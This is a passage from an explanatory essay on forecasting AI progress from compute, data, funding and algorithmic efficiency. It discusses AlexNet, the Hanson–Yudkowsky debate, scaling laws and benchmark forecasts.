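4.7 × 10^17 FLOP / 475,000 seconds ≈ 10^12 FLOP per second

This happens to equal Moravec's first estimate for the whole brain. The 1-MIPS computers that McCarthy thought sufficient would have taken about 15,000 years, if one instruction counts as one floating-point operation.

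Now suppose a forecaster knew in advance that a machine this fast would transform image recognition, and that a university group could spend $1,000 on it. In 1990, $1,000 bought 10^6 operations per second, so the price of computing had to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. Moravec reports that computer capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. The other starting points below also use his figures. The 2004 starting point comes from a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, which cost about $6 million and performed 10^13 operations per second, or 1.7 × 10^9 per $1,000.

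| Starting point | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, a $1,000 computer | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
| 1998, the power a typical AI program had | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 2004, $1,000 worth of the Virginia Tech cluster | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |

Nvidia began selling the cards at the end of 2010. The 1990 forecast matches that date almost exactly, but only if it assumes a faster doubling rate than anyone had yet seen. With the rates known in 1990, the predicted date would have been 10 to 20 years too late. The 2004 forecast had 14 more years of data but also misses, because it followed the trend in ordinary processors. The leap in affordable speed came from graphics chips, which few people outside computer games were watching.

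The choice of budget matters as much. With a budget of $10,000 and a doubling time of 18 months, the 1990 forecaster would have predicted 2015. The price of two cards also understates what the work required, because such a network takes more than one attempt to get right. Fifty trial runs would have taken nine months on the two cards.

The general rule for such errors is

error in years = doubling time × log2(error in the threshold)

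If the performance that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a tenfold error in the compute threshold moves the forecast date by 2.5 × 3.3, or about eight years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, and the same error moves the date by only 1.7 years. The slower rate applied to AlexNet because students bought their own graphics cards. Frontier language models are closer to the faster rate because their developers have raised spending quickly.

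In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Training it took about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, some 720,000 times as much as AlexNet had needed five years earlier. Better hardware price-performance would account for a factor of about four. Most of the rest came from higher spending. At the prices of the time, AlexNet's final training run used up about $9 worth of hardware, in 2020 dollars, and AlphaGo Zero's about $1.5 million. If budgets had stayed at their 2012 level, a run of that size would not have been affordable until about 2061.

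Rapid growth makes an error in the threshold less serious, but the forecast then depends on how long companies keep increasing their budgets.

### Nobody knew the threshold

All these calculations start from how large a convolutional network had to be, and how many photographs it needed, to beat hand-designed systems. Nobody knew either figure before 2012, although people knew how the networks worked.

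The obvious way to guess the date was to scale up from a network that already worked. In February 2012 Cireşan's laboratory published a digit-reading network that had taken about 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP to train. AlexNet took about 127 times as much. With price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, a forecaster relying on the digit network would have been wrong by about 17 years. Allowing for the 20 times as many images in AlexNet's training set would have cut the error to about seven years. That would have been a respectable forecast, but the digit network was published only months before AlexNet, by a laboratory that was already one of the most likely to make the advance.

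Databases make thresholds seem more obvious than they were at the time. Epoch AI's *AI models*, a catalogue of AI systems and the compute they used, lists a model as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, gathered over 1,000 citations, was historically relevant or had significant use. These criteria are sensible for recording history, but a forecaster in 1990 could not have known which models would meet them.

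Compute would not have predicted when the transformer would arrive, because large companies had enough to train one before anyone had invented it. The program with which DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in early 2016 had used about 80 times as much compute as the larger transformer of 2017. Forecasters can use trends in compute to estimate when an advance will become feasible, but if nobody has described the method yet, that date may pass unnoticed.

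More recent attempts have the same weakness. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, mentions Ajeya Cotra's later forecast, which is based on a compute threshold. One commenter quotes Cotra as saying that her estimates changed mostly because of more thinking and conversation "rather than updates from events in the world". Revising an estimate after more thought is reasonable, but if the threshold can move that much without new evidence, a precise compute trend adds little to the forecast.

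### Algorithms wait, datasets don't

Forecasters who watched data might have done better. In Edge's *What do you consider the most interesting recent [scientific] news?* (2016), the entrepreneur and scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of high-quality datasets had held AI back more than a lack of algorithms. For six well-publicised advances, he compared how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time. Subtracting those ages from the dates of the advances gives the years in the middle columns.

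| Advance | Algorithm published | Dataset available | Algorithm's lag | Dataset's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 1984 | 1991 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 1983 | 1991 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 1988 | 2005 | 17 years | 0 years |
| IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 1991 | 2010 | 20 years | 1 year |
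| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 1989 | 2010 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 1992 | 2013 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after their algorithms were proposed and less than three years after their datasets became available. Wissner-Gross inferred that the algorithms behind future breakthroughs may already be in the literature but lack the right data.

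All six algorithms were published between 1983 and 1992, while the advances were spread over 21 years. Someone who knew in 1992 which algorithms would matter still could not have told which would succeed in 1994 and which in 2015. The datasets appeared in nearly the same order as the advances, so their dates did carry information about when the advances would come.

It is hard to say how much from six cases chosen because they succeeded. Researchers normally train on the best data they can get, which is usually recent, so the lag between a dataset and the advance that used it will tend to be short whether or not data was the obstacle. Hardware would probably show the same pattern; AlexNet's graphics cards, for example, were less than two years old.

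Some of the dates are also debatable. The documents that Watson used were "updated" a year before its victory, but the oldest source in the collection, Project Gutenberg, had been putting books online for decades. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games that researchers had assembled to test game-playing programs. Wissner-Gross attributes Deep Blue's victory to a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, while Moravec cites the same victory as evidence for the role of computing power. According to Moravec, Deep Blue's builders mentioned a large database of openings and endings but mainly emphasized raw speed.

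The comparison also leaves out datasets that weren't followed by major advances. Before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li built a much smaller image collection, and no comparable breakthrough followed it. The rule "expect an advance about three years after a good dataset" would have worked for ImageNet, which came out in 2009, but only for a forecaster who recognized it as a good dataset when many of Li's colleagues doubted it. Even then, the rule would have given only about three years' notice, which is enough to help a company plan its research but would not have helped anyone forecasting in 1990.

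Wissner-Gross wrote in 2016 that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works, complete standardised examinations or even pass the Turing test within a few years, provided someone trained them on the right datasets. He was roughly right about the timing, since language models were doing well in many professional and school examinations by 2023. He was less right about the reason, because those models used the transformer, which appeared in 2017, and far more compute than anyone had used in 2016. They had also learned mostly from general text rather than from collections of examinations.

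In the same Edge collection, David Dalrymple of the MIT Media Lab objected to explaining deep learning's progress by resources alone. He argued that large companies had put money, data and machines into many kinds of machine learning, but only deep learning improved so dramatically. He added that the original neural networks would fall far short of newer ones even with modern hardware and data. He singled out one difference, the use of the same component in several places at once, as when a convolutional network applies one filter across an image. This is a fair answer to the claim that only data matters, but it doesn't help forecast the dates, because Fukushima's network already had that feature in 1980.

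### Four advances and their data

Jack Morris's 2025 Freethink essay, *There are no new ideas in AI*, extends the case for data to language models. It reduces the field's recent history to four breakthroughs and argues that each opened up a new source of data. AlexNet used ImageNet, and transformers used text from the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback let models learn from people's judgements of good and bad answers. Reasoning models learn from tools that can check answers automatically, such as calculators and compilers (programs that translate code and report errors).

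Morris thinks the underlying methods were much older. Training by reinforcement goes back to work published in 1992, and the error formula that language models use comes from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Without the transformer, he suggests, people might have trained recurrent networks on web data, or state-space models, a newer design that also processes sequences. After about a year of adjustments, researchers got a state-space model to perform about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it.

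This is at most a hint. Two designs can reach the same score because compute limits them both, or because the test can't distinguish them. The year of adjustments also suggests that a good design was not readily available.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that only one of the four sources, ImageNet, was new. It appeared three years before AlexNet. Compilers had existed for decades before anybody used one to train a reasoning model, and companies could have paid people to rate answers at any time. Web text was available too. According to Wissner-Gross, Google's 2005 translation system drew on more than 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages. BERT, a transformer that Google trained in 2018, learned from about 3.3 billion words, several hundred times less. During those 13 years, researchers lacked a method and machines that could make good use of the text they already had.

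Morris's word "unlocked" describes what happened more accurately than his title does, because new methods and cheaper compute made old data useful. Video, which he considers the most likely next source, is also already available, since people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. He expects Google to train on it once models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough, so by his own account the date depends on efficiency or computing power rather than on the availability of data.

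### Where the money went

Funding is the easiest of the three to follow, because governments announce it. A forecaster in the mid-1980s would have seen two large government programmes. Japan's trade ministry launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about 50 billion yen (around $400 million) on it over a decade. In 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began Strategic Computing and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA hoped to produce a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

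Both programmes mostly funded approaches other than neural networks. The Japanese researchers built parallel computers designed for logical inference. DARPA funded a wider range of work, including speech, vision and new kinds of computer, but placed much of its hope in expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Neither programme produced the machines its planners had described, though both trained many researchers, and work on self-driving vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon.

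The Fifth Generation project is also a test of the hardware lottery. If neural networks won because the available chips happened to suit them, machines built for logic should have given logic-based AI a chance to compete. Japan built such machines, but ordinary workstations soon caught up with them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because no mass market paid to improve logic machines year after year, as one did for graphics cards. Still, the project is some evidence that logic-based AI lacked more than suitable hardware.

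Two decades later, the programme that mattered was much smaller. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support a group led by Geoffrey Hinton that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme cost well under a million dollars a year, so by 2012 it had cost well under a hundredth of what the two earlier programmes had spent together. The money mainly paid for researchers who still believed in neural networks to meet and work together, at a time when few others were interested in them.

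A forecaster relying on total spending would therefore have wrongly thought breakthroughs were near in the 1980s and seen no sign of one in 2005. Moravec's history of AI budgets helps explain why. Funding followed politics more than the state of research. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 kept American money coming after the first programs disappointed, and support fell as the Vietnam War ended. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but there were also more groups to share it, so each still had little to spend on computers.

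The direction of funding was more informative, but only to someone who already knew which direction was right. In 2005 the share of money that went to neural networks mostly reflected other researchers' low opinion of them, which a forecaster could have learned more easily by asking. The Canadian group is famous because it succeeded. Many small programmes support unfashionable ideas that stay unfashionable for good reason, and no one has counted them. Without that count, we can't say how much a modest grant to a few stubborn people should have changed anyone's forecast.

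Funding is a better predictor of when advances will arrive once a method has been convincingly demonstrated. Before 2012, funding for deep learning mainly reflected what experts expected. After that, companies spent heavily on it because it already worked, and their budgets largely determined how soon larger versions would appear.

### The last prerequisite as a forecast

An advance can't come before its last prerequisite. If T1, T2 and so on are the dates when the prerequisites become available, then

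date of the advance ≥ the latest of T1, T2, ..., Tk

The last prerequisite for AlexNet on a budget of $1,000 was the graphics card, which went on sale about two years before the result.

Adding a prerequisite to the formula can make the latest date later but never earlier, so anyone who forgets one will tend to forecast too early. In 1990, nobody forecasting good image recognition could have listed an online labour market for labelling photographs. Uncertainty about when each prerequisite will be ready also tends to make forecasts too early. If three independent prerequisites each have an even chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all three are ready is only one in eight. For even odds overall, each needs a chance of about 79%.

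Substitutes cause the opposite error, making forecasts too late. The 2004 forecast in the table above, for example, assumed ordinary processors, but graphics cards made them unnecessary. A better algorithm can also reduce the compute an advance needs. An "earliest date" is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that no substitute exists, and that assumption has often been wrong.

The rule gives a useful date when a method already works and needs only more of a measurable resource. Moravec described vision programs that could pick out three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene but took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS they would take under four seconds, fast enough for a robot. AI programs had 500 MIPS in 1998 and their power was doubling every year, so a forecaster could have expected them to reach that speed in about 2002. A tenfold error in the estimate of the computing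 power needed would have shifted the date by just over three years. No one needed a new idea, and many people would have used the faster machines as soon as they could buy them.

Image recognition in 2011 came close to meeting these conditions. The network design was old, GPU-trained networks were winning smaller contests, the dataset was public, and an annual competition kept several groups working on the problem. A forecaster could not have known how much compute would be enough, but could reasonably have expected someone to try such a network on the dataset within a few years.

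A forecaster in 2014 could have correctly said that the transformer was affordable and that attention existed, so nothing obvious stood in its way. But this would have been equally correct if the transformer had arrived in 2025, so it would not have helped predict the date. Backpropagation was in much the same position in the early 1960s. Its mathematics was complete and computers were fast enough for a small demonstration, but that demonstration came more than two decades later.

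## Does progress come from a few large advances or many small ones?

If progress is the sum of many small advances, forecasting it doesn't require predicting any one of them. Insurers don't know whose house will burn down next year, but they can forecast total claims quite well because thousands of separate risks average out.

Suppose better methods are expected to cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 1,000 over a decade. This could take 100 improvements that each make training about 7% more efficient, or three that each make it ten times as efficient. If the improvements arrive at random at a constant rate, the standard deviation of their number is the square root of the expected number, which is 10 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Within one standard deviation, the total gain ranges from about 500-fold to 2,000-fold for the small improvements, and from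 about 19-fold to 54,000-fold for the large ones. Real improvements tend to come in bursts, as Yin and Wang found for benchmark records, so the range for small improvements is probably too narrow. Even so, the total gain from many small improvements would be far easier to forecast than the gain from three large ones.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of innovations

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the size of innovations, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly disagreed about whether a small team could build an AI that improves itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. This is much more plausible if a few huge insights remain undiscovered, since one team could find one and keep it secret, than if progress takes thousands of small insights spread across many teams.

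Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that a large community of builders and users usually accumulates the small ones. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, including better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made even his own team radically productive. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

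In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence evolved through a cascade, in which one improvement put another within reach, which led to another. Natural selection produced this sudden run of large gains without speeding up. He also emphasises insight, which MinibearRex (2012), in *Seq Rerun Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, summarises as a piece of information that makes many other problems easier. Yudkowsky admits that human evolution is a single example and that predicting cascades seems very difficult. If he is right about cascades, a long record of steady progress is weak evidence that the next decade will be steady too.

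The two debated again in 2011. Hanson wrote afterwards in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. By his account, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans completely dominate chimpanzees, and that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Both facts could mean that a few features of the brain's design matter enormously. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture, and that mental abilities might be correlated for other reasons, such as overall brain chemistry.

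Hanson based his case for small advances on research into innovation in general, which attributes most of innovation's value to many small improvements. He wrote that more widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. He added that older AI researchers saw most new designs as rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when cheaper hardware let people use old methods more vigorously. He thought new designs deserved only a little of the credit.

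AlexNet, which came a year later, fits that description well. The transformer is a harder case. It also rearranged existing parts, but Hanson's argument holds only if the rearrangement had a modest effect.

When DeepMind's Go program succeeded, Yudkowsky claimed that it confirmed his side of the debate. Hanson answered in *How Different AGI Software*, on Overcoming Bias, that a single innovation can matter a great deal to one narrow product, but general AI would resemble a nation's economy, in which large and small innovations average out. He asked anyone who thought AI was different to assemble a dataset of software innovations and show that their gains were unusually uneven. Researchers have since done something similar for language models.

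### Measuring the gain from better methods

Researchers compare methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP and a new one needs 10^19, the gain is 10. Gains from successive improvements multiply, so researchers usually compare their logarithms. If one improvement gives a tenfold gain and another a hundredfold gain, the first accounts for a third of the total logarithmic gain and the second for two-thirds.

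Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts each model's performance from its size, amount of training data and publication date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to 14 months. Extrapolating that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a reduction of about 22,000-fold in the compute needed. They attributed more of the improvement in performance to growth in compute than to better algorithms.

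They put the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, which makes its share

log(7.2) / log(22,000) = 0.20

or about 20% of the logarithmic gain. They describe this as nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. The transformer was a major advance on these figures, but other improvements contributed a further 3,000-fold, which is roughly what Hanson would have expected.

This trend is smooth because the formula assumes that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate, and the data only determine how fast. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but usually only a slight one for the other years, and concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic acceleration. They also warned that they had never directly observed a gain as large as 22,000-fold,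 and that some innovations may do little at small scale.

### Taking the improvements apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind overall algorithmic progress. They ran ablations, in which they trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as how the model represents word order or the method that adjusts its weights. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain, and some made almost no difference.

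The gains also overlapped. Going from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent network before the transformer, to a modern transformer with all the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Presumably some of the improvements fix the same problems, so a model that already has one benefits less from another. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate progress.

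Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for improvements they hadn't tested. These were about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was still 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Their explanation is that the largest gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that would always remain. The rest fell with training compute, C, according to

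loss - 1.9 = A × C^(-α)

where A and α are constants for each kind of network. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the transformer's avoidable loss by 19%, but the LSTM's by only 14%. The gap in efficiency grows as both get better. At an avoidable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much.

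Setting the two losses equal shows how the transformer's gain depends on the compute used to train it:

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 - 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A transformer built with 2017 components had an α of 0.089, so six years of refinements barely changed how well transformers scaled.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model, so that with ten times the compute, developers would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Their recommendation is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. The two rules give similar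 results within the range that Kaplan's group tested, but the results differ more and more at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7-fold | 16% |
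| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

On this estimate, two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This seems to fit Yudkowsky's view much better than Hanson's, although one of the two changes corrected an earlier rule for allocating compute and was not a deep insight about thinking.

The contrast with the 20% that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer may come largely from their formula. It gave the transformer almost the same gain at every scale, 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10^25. If the true gain grew as developers used more compute each year, they would probably have attributed much of that growth to steady progress over time.

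### How much depends on one exponent

The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million weights and used around 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 assumes that the same curves continue over another five orders of magnitude of compute.

Small errors in α produce large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. The transformer's α and the LSTM's differ by only 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues made this difference 25% smaller or larger while keeping performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they didn't keep any measured point fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. They report that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The conclusion that a few changes dominate is therefore more reliable than any particular estimate of the total.

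Both conclusions could be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) with equal care for both architectures, but they couldn't search every setting at every model size. As a warning, they cite an older training method that researchers long considered inferior for transformers, until a 2025 study found it did almost as well with the right settings.

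The remaining gap between Gundlach and colleagues' total and the earlier one is also hard to interpret. They compare 3,360-fold with 22,000-fold and suggest that the 6.5-fold gap might come from better data or many small innovations that they missed. But their estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues' covers 2014 to 2023. If the compute needed halved every eight months for 11 years, the total would be about 93,000-fold and the gap would be 28-fold. However, Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that the earlier method overestimates progress by about a factor of ten, because the models with better methods also tended to use more compute. Correcting for this would remove most of the gap.

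They tested nothing introduced after 2023, so their results don't cover reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If so, this one change improved models more than all the refinements to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 combined.

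### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect the effect of better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025) argued that most of the progress came from better data, though it accepted that new training methods and designs had recently begun to contribute more.

In September 2026, Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

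The 2019 training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and contained only about nine billion tokens. By 2025 developers were starting from scrapes of the whole web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of this work is better extraction, filtering and removal of duplicates, which fits Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's.

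The two sets of experiments are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han tested only transformer recipes, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important change. Both groups found that later refinements to the transformer gave fairly small gains. The gains Patel and Han measured from newer data and newer recipes also overlapped. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold.

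Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for the largest models. Filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare for bad text, whereas a large model can learn from a bigger and messier collection. The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on a varied collection that included computer code, patents and legal opinions scored lower than those trained on the 2019 text, probably because the tests were mostly ordinary English questions.

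They also think efficiency understates the value of better model designs. Training runs tend to break down as models and computer clusters grow, and many innovations prevent this without reducing the compute needed for a given score. If this is right, a large advance like the transformer delivers its full benefit only with many small ones, and dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats both explanations as plausible. It suggests that most of the measured progress might come from data quality, and that much of it might come from using a handful of scale-dependent changes at ever larger scales.

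### A smooth trend from one invention

Suppose somebody invents a method that is ten times as efficient as the old one at current scale, and nobody invents anything else for five years. Suppose also that its gain grows with compute as the transformer's does. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The gain over the old method would then grow by

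4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.7

each year, from 10 to 17, 29, 49, 84 and finally 142. On a logarithmic chart this is a straight line. Someone who saw only the chart might conclude that researchers had made a steady stream of small discoveries, but they would have made none after the first year.

Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. As compute increases, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

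A smooth trend in efficiency is therefore poor evidence that advances are numerous or that anyone can predict the next one, though it can still be useful for forecasting. In 2018, someone who knew how LSTMs and transformers scaled could have predicted much of the gain up to 2023 from the growth of compute alone. But they could not have used the same calculation to predict when a method that scales even better would replace the transformer.

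The two explanations also imply different effects on efficiency if training compute stops growing. If many small discoveries drive efficiency, it should keep improving for a while. If most of the gain comes from using one or two methods at larger scales, efficiency should stall at about the same time as compute, even if researchers are as inventive as before.

### Jumps in other technologies

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common large jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search for such jumps in 37 technological trends by the research group AI Impacts (Grace's summary gives the number as 38). The researchers extrapolated each trend and calculated how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, 100 years of progress had come in five,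 which was a jump of 95 years.

Researchers found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. One was the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Other events included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, a superconductor discovered in 1987 and a pyramid. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, so most progress came in smaller steps.

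The main objection is that the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) calls the results a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The results also depend on the choice of measure. Four of the ten events were jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and product features such as the size of ships jumped far more often than other measures.

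Some of the jumps came from gradual improvements. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then became steadily faster and flew further. The first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record for crossing speed jumped by centuries' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump when intercontinental missiles arrived. The shape of a record therefore doesn't by itself show whether progress came from a few large inventions or many small ones.

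AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI. Chess programs improved smoothly, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition, which covered just two years. But measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them hard to find in a field that moves quickly. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, ten years of progress in language models is a gain of about 33,000-fold, and a new method would have to produce that whole gain at once to count as even a moderate jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. That is about four years of progress, so the transformer would not count as a jump by this standard.

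## How well forecasters have anticipated advances since 2018

The transformer's growing advantage over older networks is much easier to measure now than it was to foresee in 2017, so a fair test of forecasters has to use what they wrote beforehand. They have written a great deal since about 2018. Most of their forecasts are about performance, such as the best model's score on a test by a given date. Far fewer are about the method that will produce that score, and people have often predicted one correctly but not the other.

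### Scaling laws as forecasts

In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. A team could therefore train a network on small parts of its data, plot the errors and estimate how well the network would do if trained on all the data.

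In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published similar curves for transformers that predict text. When compute was well divided between model size and data, the loss followed

loss ∝ C^(-0.05)

where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The exponent is smaller than the ones Gundlach and colleagues found, partly because Kaplan's group did not first subtract the loss that no model can remove.

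OpenAI soon tested the curve with GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. The model extended the trend by about two orders of magnitude of compute, and its loss was close to the prediction. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Hardly any other AI forecasts have stayed accurate when extrapolated so far.

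Scaling laws held up for one method at a time. Hestness and colleagues had found that better network designs lowered the error without changing the exponent, which sets how quickly error falls as data grows. A forecaster who generalized from this would have expected the transformer's advantage over the LSTM to stay about the same as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues later found different exponents for the two, though they varied compute rather than data alone. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also failed at larger scales.

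Loss is also a poor guide to which abilities a model will have. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% would raise the share of such problems it solves from 11% to 60%. Accuracy on each step may have risen smoothly with compute, but anyone looking only at final answers would see a jump. Forecasting that jump would require knowing how loss translates into accuracy on each step of that task.

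OpenAI's results for GPT-4 were mixed on predictability. The company predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems quite well from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks a year ahead. The best model then solved about 7% of MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

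The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which appeared in the last days of the forecast period. Google trained a large language model further on scientific text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Most of these techniques were public or obvious by early 2022, but the forecasters had to give their numbers before anyone had shown how well they worked together. The forecasters, who were asked only to predict a score, missed it largely because the method changed.

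The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, found the same kind of error over a longer period. In 2022 it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments) to forecast AI results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

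The errors on these four questions are closer to one mistake than to four, because the same language models raised all the scores. Anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 would probably have got every question wrong. Expertise in AI helped somewhat, but forecasters with good general records still made these errors.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent and badly for tasks it can hardly do at all. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could write down rules for it. A few years later, some economists described AI as cheap prediction, which fitted the systems of the mid-2010s but not the ones that write text and code. In both cases, people mistook the main method of the time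 for a permanent feature of AI.

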